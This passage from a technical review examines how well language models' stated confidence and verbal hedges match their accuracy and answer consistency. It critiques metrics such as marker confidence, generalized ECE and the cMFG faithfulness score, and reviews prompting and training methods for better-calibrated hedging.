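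*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), also from September, examined the wrong answers of models from six labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models stated confidence above 80 for 120 of the 167 wrong answers (72%) and below 50 for only 15. These counts alone are weak evidence about calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model makes some mistakes at high confidence. The study's stronger evidence of overconfidence is that models often reported 90–100% confidence and were right far less often than that.

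The hardest test so far used open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It stated a probability for each on August 12, 2026, and worked on them until September 1. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or not clearly formulated, which left 87. The model resolved nine of these, with proofs checked by computer.

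| Stated probability | Problems | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's mean stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of the problems, giving an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% about 0.093. The AUROC was still 0.714, because the model resolved a larger share of the problems it had given higher probabilities. It resolved four of the 17 problems at 75% or above and five of the other 70.

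The AUROC is uncertain because it rests on nine successes, five of which belong to two groups of closely related problems. The selection also exaggerates the overconfidence. The model kept only problems that it rated at 50% or more, and so kept the ones whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its estimates for the problems it passed over may have been more accurate. The model was also predicting whether it would find an answer, which is a different task from rating one it has already written. A mathematician could still use the numbers to decide which conjectures the model should attempt first, but not to estimate how many it will solve.

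## How often answers are right when the model says "probably" or "I'm certain"

A stated confidence of 70% is easy to test, because about 70% of such answers should be right, but "probably" has no fixed value. Researchers can take a value from surveys of readers, or use the share of the model's "probably" answers that are right. If that share is 90%, a user who knows it can read this model's "probably" as 90%, even though most people mean less by the word. This only works if the share is similar on new questions.

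### Linguistic calibration in an early chatbot

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) made an early check of this kind in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They called a chatbot linguistically calibrated if the doubt it expresses matches how likely its answers are to be wrong. They put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk, and three people labelled each answer for tone and correctness.

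BlenderBot got only about 5% of the questions right. Annotators judged 1,062 of its 3,793 answers to be confident, and 13.7% of those were right, compared with roughly 1% of the rest. Its confident tone was badly misleading, since most of the confident answers were wrong, but they were still right more often than the others.

Mielke and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate, from BlenderBot's activations, how likely each answer was to be right. A modified BlenderBot reworded the answers, sounding confident only when the estimate was high enough. The share of confident answers that were right rose to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72. Only 28 right answers sounded confident, down from about 145. Overall accuracy stayed at about 5%, so most of the right answers now came with a hedge.

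### Marker confidence

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* turns the track record into a formal measure. The marker confidence of a marker $W$, for a model $M$ on a dataset $D$, is

$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{\text{number of right answers containing } W}{\text{number of answers containing } W}$$

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 of them are right, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 75%. Liu and Cohan later adapted this measure by replacing accuracy with answer consistency.

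The experiment tested seven instruction-tuned models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, medicine, law and the mixed subjects of MMLU. All the questions were yes/no or multiple choice, and the researchers prompted each model to follow its answer with exactly one marker. They put answers without a marker in a separate group. They calculated marker confidence on each dataset's training questions, then used it to predict accuracy on test questions from the same dataset and from the other six. In a separate run, they asked for a number from 0 to 100.

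| Measure | Average | Range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, same dataset | 8.2% | 4.8–10.6% |
| Calibration error, different dataset | 17.7% | 10.4–24.8% |
| Calibration error of stated numbers | 16.6% | 7.6–24.5% |
| Variation of one marker between datasets | 23.4% | 15.7–31.3% |
| Variation between markers in one dataset | 19.8% | 14.3–23.8% |
| Rank correlation of markers between datasets | 0.21 | 0.11–0.37 |
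| Correlation of marker confidence with dataset accuracy | 0.76 | 0.61–0.88 |

The two variation measures are standard deviations divided by the mean.

Within a dataset, a marker's past accuracy predicts fairly well how often new answers with that marker are right. Its calibration error was lower than that of the stated numbers for every model except GPT-4o. This comparison favors the markers, though, because the researchers fitted the markers' values to answers already graded right or wrong but used the stated numbers without adjustment. Correcting the numbers with the same training questions would make the test fairer.

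On a different dataset, the error roughly doubled, and for six of the seven models it was higher than the error of the stated numbers. A variation of 23.4% means that a marker with an average confidence of 70% typically moves by about 16 points between datasets. The correlation of 0.76 indicates that it moves mostly with question difficulty. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model's accuracy on a dataset is the weighted average of its marker confidences. But a model that used "certain" with a stable meaning would write it less often on hard questions, and answers containing it would be right about as often as on easy ones.

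The researchers also fault the models for failing to express strong doubt, because only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker with a confidence below 10%. This criticism seems misplaced. Even a model that honestly says "I have no idea" and guesses should get about 50% of yes/no questions right and 20–25% of the others, so a marker below 10% would mean that the model did worse than chance.

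### The same phrase on easy and hard questions

Suppose a model has this record on two sets of questions:

| Marker | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| "certain" | 95% | 60% |
| "fairly certain" | 85% | 45% |
| "probably" | 75% | 35% |
| "not sure" | 60% | 20% |

The markers rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation between the columns is 1. Within either set, a user with limited time should check the "not sure" answers first. But a user who reads "fairly certain" can't tell whether the answer has an 85% or a 45% chance of being right without knowing how hard the question is for this model, and people often ask a model because they don't know the subject. A "not sure" answer to an easy question is more likely to be right than a "fairly certain" answer to a hard one.

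Pooling the easy and hard questions hides the problem. If half of the "fairly certain" answers come from each set, 65% of them are right, and a table that translates the phrase as 65% has no calibration error on the pooled data. But 65% is still 20 points too low for the easy questions and 20 points too high for the hard ones. If 80% of the "fairly certain" answers come from easy questions, the pooled accuracy rises to 77%, even though the model hasn't changed.

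The real models did worse than this, since their markers didn't keep their order either. The more accurate models had more consistent markers. Across the seven models, overall accuracy correlated at −0.88 with how much a model's markers varied between datasets and at 0.75 with how stable their ranking was.

### Rare markers, topics and prompts

Some of the instability is sampling noise. If "unsure" appears once and the answer happens to be right, its marker confidence is 100%. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* gives confidence intervals of about 23% for a marker with 10 uses, 10% for 50 uses and 5% for 200. These are the usual 95% margins of error, in percentage points either way, for a marker that is right about 85% of the time. For a marker that is right about half the time, the margins are about 31, 14 and 7 points.

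The main analysis of variation and ranking included markers with as few as 10 uses. When the researchers required at least 100 uses, the average rank correlation stayed at 0.21, so rare markers don't explain the unstable order. But the variation between markers within a dataset fell from 19.8% to 12.2%, so some of the apparent differences in meaning between markers may have been noise.

A marker can also have high accuracy because of the topics it appears in. Suppose a model writes "definitely" mostly in arithmetic answers and "I believe" mostly in legal ones. If it is better at arithmetic, "definitely" will have the higher accuracy, even if neither marker separates right from wrong answers within either subject. Mielke and colleagues found that a network given only the question predicted BlenderBot's correctness almost as well as one also given the answer. Topic could also explain part of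 the gap that Zhou and colleagues found between answers with strengtheners (53% right) and answers with weakeners (32% right), because their questions came from 57 subjects. Comparing markers within one subject and one level of difficulty would test this.

Changing the difficulty of the questions seems to affect the ranking less than changing the subject. Between a school-level and a harder set of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B. Both values are well above the same models' averages over all pairs of datasets (0.12 and 0.11), though the researchers consider them low and take them as evidence that difficulty changes the ranking.

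The prompt also affects how often marked answers are right. A model that must add a marker to every answer will attach "I'm certain" to many answers it would otherwise have left unmarked, so accuracy measured with required markers may not apply to markers the model uses spontaneously. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* also prompted models to use markers. On average over five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B and 49% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models' overall error rates rise in the same order (about 22%, 48% and 61%), so these figures mostly reflect how much each model knows.

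*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) describes a question-answering system in which a separate small network, rather than the model itself, decides how confidently to word each piece of the model's knowledge and passes this on as a hedge. The confidence also depends on how useful the fact is, so a fact with a 50% chance of being true gets a confidence of 67% if it would help answer the question and 20% if it is peripheral. Measuring the accuracy of answers with such hedges would therefore test the small network more than the model's own judgment.

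### Fitting a value to each phrase

An answer can contain several markers, and then a simple count can't assign the result to one of them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, treat the answer's confidence as the average of its markers' values. Their method, VOCAL, searches for the values that best predict which answers are right:

$$\min_{c}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl[z_i\log\bar{c}_i+(1-z_i)\log(1-\bar{c}_i)\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{j,k}W_{jk}(c_j-c_k)^2$$

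Here $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if not, and $\bar{c}_i$ is the average value of its markers. If every answer had one marker and $\gamma$ were zero, the best value for each marker would be the observed accuracy of the answers containing it. The last term helps with rare markers by pulling the values of similar markers together. By default, the similarity $W_{jk}$ is based on shared three-grams rather than meaning. If these are three-letter sequences, "likely" and "unlikely" have a similarity of 0.67, although they mean opposite things. The small weight on this term limits the effect of such mismatches.

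For GPT-4o on science questions, some of the fitted values were far from the values people give the same phrases:

| Phrase | Fitted for GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| "I think" | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| "almost certain" | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| "very likely" | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| "likely" | 0.000 | 0.655 |

These values probably aren't accuracies. The 11 published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and all are multiples of 1/31 to three decimals. That would be a strange coincidence if each came from a different number of answers, but it could easily happen if Duan and colleagues rescaled the values to fill the range, as they did with their scores before computing calibration error. If so, the 0 for "likely" means only that it was the lowest marker on the list, and it may have been rare. The order of the markers is more informative than the numbers, though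 it is also odd, with "I think" well above "very likely".

Fitted values separate right answers from wrong ones better than human values do. On school mathematics, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.41 with the human values, which is worse than chance, and about 0.6 with the fitted ones. On the science questions, values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72.

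### Scoring phrases that cover a range

A single value per phrase ignores the disagreement between readers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, adapted the expected calibration error (ECE) to phrases that stand for a distribution. Each answer contributes to every confidence bin, with a weight equal to the share of the phrase's distribution that falls in that bin. The accuracy in bin $m$ becomes

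$$\text{accuracy}_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

where $w_{nm}$ is the weight of answer $n$ in the bin and $y_n$ is 1 if the answer is right.

Suppose "probably" puts a quarter of its weight at 60%, half at 70% and a quarter at 80%. A model uses it in ten answers and gets seven right. The accuracy is 70% in all three bins, so the gaps are 10, 0 and 10 points and the weighted error is 0.05. If "probably" meant only 70%, the error would be zero. The generalized score therefore penalizes a phrase for being vague even when its average is right, and it isn't comparable with an ordinary ECE.

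Wang and colleagues also tested whether phrases or numbers are better calibrated. To keep the comparison fair, they used each phrase's average value and the ordinary ECE:

| Model | SciQ, numbers | SciQ, phrases | TruthfulQA, numbers | TruthfulQA, phrases | TruthfulQA, phrases after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
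| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Phrases had the lower error every time. The models chose from 12 phrases whose distributions GPT-4o had written, so the result depends on the meanings GPT-4o assigned to them. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* reports a similar result across 80 models. Confidence that a judge model inferred from the wording did roughly 10% better on ECE and AUROC than stated numbers or token probabilities, though the judge's own knowledge of the answers may have contributed.

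The correction in the last column swaps phrases, for example changing 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe". It mostly made the models sound more doubtful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where about a third of their answers were right. After correction, all three models had a Brier score of 0.21. Using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.22 or 0.23, so the corrected phrases did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

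How often people are right when they use a given phrase also varies with the topic. Wang and colleagues compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients. The radiologists tended to be underconfident about common findings and overconfident about ambiguous ones such as infection.

### Rewriting answers to match the record

Yeh and colleagues use the generalized ECE to test their rewriting system, Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration. The system estimates a confidence for each answer from its original wording, from token probabilities, or from how closely 20 repeated answers agree in meaning. It then corrects the average confidence with Platt scaling fitted on 30% of the questions, and uses the result as the target for rewriting.

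On the remaining questions, over five models and three benchmarks, rewriting reduced the error by 38–43% when the estimate came from the wording and by 45–59% when it came from repeated answers. The AUROC of the rewritten answers improved much less:

| Benchmark | Original wording | Rewritten from wording | Rewritten from repeated answers | Model asked to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.513 | 0.533 | 0.636 | 0.565 |
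| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.588 | 0.521 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.664 | 0.627 |

The original answers sounded about 80% sure on every benchmark, while their accuracy ranged from 49% to 72%. Making them all sound less sure brings confidence closer to accuracy, but a reader still can't tell which answers to doubt. Sampling repeated answers helps somewhat with that, but it requires generating 20 answers per question.

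Corrections fitted on one benchmark also reduced the error on the others, which seems to conflict with the poor transfer of marker confidence. This is probably because the models were overconfident on all three benchmarks, so a general instruction to sound less sure helped on each. The same instruction would increase the error on questions where a model is already too cautious. With repeated answers as the signal, a correction fitted on MMLU reduced the error on SQuAD 2.0 by 31%, compared with 59% for one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 itself.

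The same three models that rated the phrases for the system's lexicon also judged how sure the rewritten answers sounded. Because the system's wording was based on those models' ratings, its gains could well be smaller with human readers.

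## Comparing hedges with the consistency of repeated answers

A model's hedges can match its own uncertainty even if they are a poor guide to accuracy. Researchers test this by asking each question many times and checking whether the model hedges most where its answers vary. The test needs no answer key, but it depends on a judge's rating of the tone, a count of contradictions between answers and a method of averaging the results. The averaging can favor a model that hedges everything equally over one that imperfectly adjusts its tone to its uncertainty.

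### Scoring a single answer

Most of this work uses a score that Yona and colleagues proposed. It takes four steps:

1. A judge model extracts the assertion from the answer. In "I think it's Dodoma", the assertion is that the capital is Dodoma.
2. The judge rates the assertion's decisiveness from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the assertion from the wording alone.
3. The judge compares the assertion with 20 further answers from the model. The model's confidence is the share that don't contradict it.
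4. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence.

If an answer has several assertions, the score uses the average gap:

$$F = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|d_j-c_j|$$

Here $d_j$ is the decisiveness of assertion $j$, $c_j$ is the model's confidence in it, and $n$ is the number of assertions.

Suppose a model answers "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma", and 8 of the 20 further answers name another city, so its confidence is 0.6. The plain statement has a decisiveness of 1, so the gap is 0.4 and the score is 0.6. If the model had written "It's probably Dodoma" and readers took that as 60% sure, the score would be 1. An answer that sounds only 20% sure would also score 0.6, because the score penalizes too much doubt as heavily as too little.

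Adding obvious facts can raise the score. "Tanzania is in East Africa. Its capital is Dodoma" contains one assertion with no gap and one with a gap of 0.4, so it scores 0.8, although the doubtful claim about the capital still has no hedge. This has little effect on the studies below, which mostly use one-sentence answers, but it would matter for essays.

Twenty repeats also give only a rough estimate of confidence. If 60% of a model's answers are compatible with the assertion in the long run, the estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of 0.11. Even a model whose tone perfectly matched its true consistency would therefore score about 0.93 on average, rather than 1.

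The judge seems to count contradictions reliably. Yona and colleagues labelled 100 examples themselves, and confidence scores based on their labels had a correlation of 0.97 with those based on the judge's. Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and found it right on 92 of 100 pairs. They had to tell it to ignore hedges, because a judge can mistake "It's almost impossible that she wrote it" for a contradiction of "She wrote it".

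Rating the tone is harder. In a test reported in *MetaFaith*, the original prompt's ratings of 300 answers with added hedges had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.67 for the study's own prompt and judge. Some of the mismatch in the earliest results may therefore come from the judge.

### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average of these scores would be misleading because, if a model never hedges, the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's confidence in it. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 would therefore have an average faithfulness of 0.8.

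Yona and colleagues therefore use the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. It sorts answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), averages the faithfulness scores in each bin, and then averages the ten results:

$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\bar{F}_b$$

Here $\bar{F}_b$ is the average faithfulness in bin $b$. Every level of confidence counts equally, which makes it easier to compare models that differ in consistency but gives a bin with five answers as much influence as one with 500.

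The first results are now mainly of historical interest. Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models available in early 2024. They used 932 questions from PopQA, many about obscure films, books and people, and a similar number from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and had cMFG scores between 0.52 and 0.57. Since all the answers were equally firm, the differences between these scores depend only on where the confidence values fell within the bins.

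Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the highest score in the study, but only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding four example answers to the prompt lowered its PopQA score to 0.53 and raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. No other combination of model, prompt and dataset scored above 0.59. Even in two of the best combinations, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence.

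Asking a model to hedge can also change its answer. Asked who wrote the screenplay of *The Dress*, one model named Harold Pinter under the ordinary prompt. When asked to hedge, it said it was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. Comparing the two prompts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

The score also leaves out refusals. The models declined to answer about 1% of questions under the ordinary prompt and 10% when asked to hedge. A model that said "I don't know" on exactly the questions where its answers vary would communicate its uncertainty well, but its cMFG wouldn't reflect that.

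### The score of a constant tone

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline because a model gets that score if it always answers decisively. But other tones that ignore the model's confidence score higher. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always sounds equally sure, with decisiveness $d$, has an expected score of

$$1-\int_0^1|d-v|\,dv = \frac{1}{2}+d(1-d)$$

where $v$ is the model's confidence. The formula gives 0.5 for $d=1$ and 0.75 for $d=0.5$. The table adds some other cases:

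| Tone | Expected cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always completely sure | 0.50 |
| Always 90% sure | 0.59 |
| Always 70% sure | 0.71 |
| Always 50% sure | 0.75 |
| Random, anywhere from 0 to 100% sure | 0.67 |
| Exactly reversed (20% sure when confidence is 80%) | 0.50 |
| Completely sure below 50% confidence, completely doubtful above it | 0.25 |
| Always equal to confidence | 1.00 |

A model that began every answer with a phrase readers take as 50% would therefore beat Gemini Ultra's 0.70, although readers couldn't tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random tone. That holds if the model switches at random between complete certainty and complete doubt, but a tone drawn evenly from the whole range scores 0.67.

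The metric captures a real difference, since a model that always sounds 50% sure is never off by more than 50 points, while one that always sounds certain can be off by 100. But a score can rise from 0.5 to 0.7 entirely because the model sounds less sure across the board. If confidence is spread evenly, only a score above 0.75 proves that the model's tone varies with its confidence.

Later papers haven't corrected the baseline. *MetaFaith* treats 0.5 as the score for a tone unrelated to confidence, as do Liu and Cohan. Eikema and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case for an unrelated tone and give 0 as the score for a reversed one. But when confidence is spread evenly, an exactly reversed tone scores 0.5, and no tone can score below 0.25.

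As a simple check, researchers could shuffle a model's decisiveness ratings among its answers, recompute the score and report the difference. Shuffling preserves how sure the model sounds overall but removes any connection between the ratings and particular questions.

### Prompting for better hedges

*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models, ten datasets and five prompts, with 1,000 questions from most datasets. One prompt didn't mention uncertainty. The other four asked for it in different ways, for example by telling the model to express its confidence "as a human would".

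Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without such a request, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. The second range is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best prompt after seeing the scores, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. No single wording worked best across models.

Many individual scores are surprisingly low. Without a request to hedge, Tulu3-8B scored 0.14 on SciQ's science questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on HaluEval, which asks whether an answer contains a made-up claim. Both scores are below the minimum of 0.25 for evenly spread confidence, probably because empty bins counted as zeros. If so, a perfectly faithful model that answered every question consistently and firmly would fill only the top bin and score at most 0.1.

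One of the study's comparisons supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced answer consistency with the model's stated confidence, averaged over 20 answers, the scores for four models fell to between 0.02 and 0.10. Stated confidence is usually near the maximum, and so is the decisiveness of an answer without hedges, so the two should have agreed well. If empty bins do count as zeros, easy datasets will tend to score badly because they produce few inconsistent answers. This would also fit the finding that several models had lower cMFG scores where their accuracy was higher.

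This affects one of the study's main conclusions, that existing calibration methods can damage faithfulness. Two of the three methods lowered cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29, but changes in how the confidence values were distributed across the bins could have caused much of that drop. The third method, temperature scaling, raised the score in about half of the tests.

The study also reports correlations between decisiveness and confidence, most of them weak (about −0.2 to 0.2). These correlations compare averages for whole datasets, so they can't show whether a model hedges on the questions where its answers vary.

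The researchers then tried telling models that they were good at judging their own uncertainty. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts along these lines. The best type of prompt described the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning an accurate sense of its own confidence, and gave examples of hedges with matching probabilities. To separate the two ingredients, they also tested the examples alone. These are the results on PopQA, with each range covering the prompts from the two writers:

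| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

*MetaFaith* calls the description of the model's self-knowledge crucial, but the examples alone account for at least half of each gain. A list of hedges may simply make a model hedge more. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, so a more doubtful tone overall could produce all of these scores.

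Human annotators preferred the new answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. This is good evidence that people find the new answers more helpful, but annotators can't tell from an answer how consistent the model would be over 20 repeats.

### Training a model on its own consistency

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge in proportion to their consistency. The models were OLMo2 in two sizes and Tülu3 8B, in versions that had had instruction tuning but no preference training. The training data required no correct answers:

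1. Collect ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Convert that share into a phrase from their scale, such as "very likely" for 80–90%.
4. Add the phrase to the answer. One version has another language model work it into the sentence, and the other appends a short sentence such as "It is likely."
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

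Generating the data took 15 hours and training a model took about 2.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The cMFG scores on 932 new PopQA questions were:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge | Trained, phrase in sentence | Trained, phrase appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

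The gains from the first training version carried over to other trivia datasets. OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. It also scored 0.80 on PopQA after training with a different set of phrases, so the result doesn't depend on one set.

The trained model scored 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 that a constant 50% tone would score, but it did so while varying its tone. It called about a third of its PopQA answers "impossible" and a fifth "almost impossible", and spread the rest over the other seven phrases. If it had assigned the same mix of phrases to its answers at random, the expected score would be about 0.63, taking the middle of each phrase's range and assuming evenly spread confidence. The actual score is 0.15 higher, which is good evidence that the model learned to fit the phrase to the question.

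The trained model also predicts its consistency without sampling, because it writes the hedge as part of a single answer. This makes it more practical than methods that generate 20 answers every time. But faithfulness fell after training on 94 of the 932 questions, and the largest drops were mainly on questions that the model answered consistently but now hedged too much.

Training barely changed the answers themselves. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on PopQA, 3.3 on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA. Eikema and colleagues also grouped repeated answers by meaning and found little change in how often each answer appeared.

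However, the wording can seriously mislead readers. One trained answer reads, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This correctly signals low confidence, but readers may take it as a claim that someone else directed the film. "It is impossible that..." is an even firmer denial, although the model's confidence in the answer might be as high as 10%. A person in the same position would say "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley." The cMFG score doesn't reflect this problem because its tone rating counts a firm denial as doubt.

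### Letting each model define its own markers

All the results so far interpret hedges the way people do. Liu and Cohan tested whether models follow a stable private code instead. For each marker $E$, model $M$ and dataset $D$, they calculated a marker internal confidence:

$$\text{MIC}(E,M,D)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E}\text{conf}_M(s)$$

Here $S$ is the number of sentences that contain the marker, and $\text{conf}_M(s)$ is the model's consistency on sentence $s$ over 20 more answers. If a model writes "likely" in 100 sentences and its average consistency on them is 0.7, then "likely" has a value of 0.7 for that model on that dataset. Marker confidence is the analogous measure that averages accuracy instead of consistency.

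The study tested 13 models on 11 datasets covering trivia, science, general knowledge, reading comprehension and detecting made-up claims. The models were prompted to hedge, so the values may not apply to spontaneous hedges. Sentences without a marker counted as "no hedge".

These are some of the values for Qwen3-32B:

| Marker | SimpleQA (hard trivia) | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
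| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On two of the datasets, the markers rank roughly as a human reader would expect. But "possibly" on a science question indicates much more consistency than "probably" on hard trivia, so someone who learned from trivia what this model's markers indicate would misread them on science exams. The likely reason is that all the markers indicate more consistency on datasets where the model is more consistent overall. Accuracy-based values have the same weakness, probably for the same reason.

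To measure how well the code holds up, Liu and Cohan took each marker's value from one set of questions and used it to predict the model's consistency on others. Averaged over the 13 models, the prediction was off by 0.12 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.20 on a different dataset. They also measured the spread of marker values within a dataset (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and how well the order of the markers held up between datasets. The table shows seven of the models:

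| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other dataset | Spread | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
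| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even a useless marker will predict its consistency with a small error. A natural baseline for comparison would be the error from predicting the dataset's average consistency for every sentence. The difference would show how much the markers improve the prediction.

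The rank correlations average 0.73 over all 13 models, but they depend heavily on the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the "no hedge" category, the average falls to about 0.4, and the correlation drops for 11 of the 13 models. It falls from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and to almost zero for Gemini-3-Flash. Rare markers don't seem to explain the unstable order. In five models that Liu and Cohan checked, requiring at least 100 uses per marker instead of ten hardly changed the original correlations.

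For many models, whether an answer contains a hedge seems to be a more stable signal of consistency than which hedge it contains. There are exceptions. On SciQ, for example, GPT-5's unhedged sentences have a value of 0.74, below the 0.81 for "most likely". Its value for "often" is 0.89, but "often" usually describes how frequently something happens and needn't express doubt.

Individual answers can also be far from a marker's average. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but none of its repeated answers contradicted this. The average for "uncertain" on that dataset was 0.35.

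### Do markers have to cluster?

Liu and Cohan argue that models barely distinguish between their markers, because the marker values within a dataset lie close together. The spreads in their results table run from 0.08 to 0.29, but the text gives the range as 0.17 to 0.29, which leaves out Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro (both 0.08) and GPT-5 (0.16).

If a model answers nearly every question consistently, its confidence will be close to 1 on nearly all of them, and the marker values will cluster there too, however carefully the model chooses its words. In response to this objection, Liu and Cohan report that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each dataset. They also found no meaningful correlation between the width of that range and the spread of marker values.

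The reply only partly answers the objection. A range depends on just the two most extreme answers, so a dataset can have the full range even if the model is perfectly consistent on 98% of the questions. The share of inconsistent answers would be more informative.

High consistency makes the markers' values more likely to cluster, but it doesn't force them to. A model that is usually consistent could use "perhaps" only for the few questions where its answers vary. If those were 2% of 5,000 questions, "perhaps" would appear in 100 sentences, enough to give it a low value and separate it clearly from the other markers. The values cluster when a model also hedges answers that it gives consistently, which is the failure the study is designed to detect.

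However, the measure of spread makes the most consistent models look worse. Marker values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have the same gaps between them as values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, but the first set has a spread of 0.27 and the second has a spread of 0.09. This could partly explain why stronger models had lower spreads.

It's also unclear how large the spread should be. Suppose a model used five phrases exactly as people understand them, from "possible" (about 48%) to "certain" (about 95%). Its spread would be 0.23, using the midpoints from Eikema and colleagues' scale. Five of the 13 models had a spread at least that large, so a low number alone doesn't show that their markers are too similar. The order of the markers also changes between datasets, which is stronger evidence against a private code.

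Liu and Cohan also repeated the test on four models with a prompt based on *MetaFaith*, which described the model as having excellent self-awareness. The spread of marker values fell in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B. The values should have moved further apart if such prompts mainly helped models choose the right hedge for each answer. The result is consistent with the suspicion that much of the gain in cMFG comes from a general change of tone, although this version of the prompt didn't include the examples of hedges.

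### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Answer consistency can't reveal a falsehood that a model has learned thoroughly. If a model wrongly answers "Dar es Salaam" all 20 times, the plain statement gets a perfect faithfulness score. "I'm not sure, but maybe Dar es Salaam" would serve the user better, but it scores only 0.3 if readers take it to mean 30% sure. A model trained on its own consistency would learn to call the wrong answer "certain".

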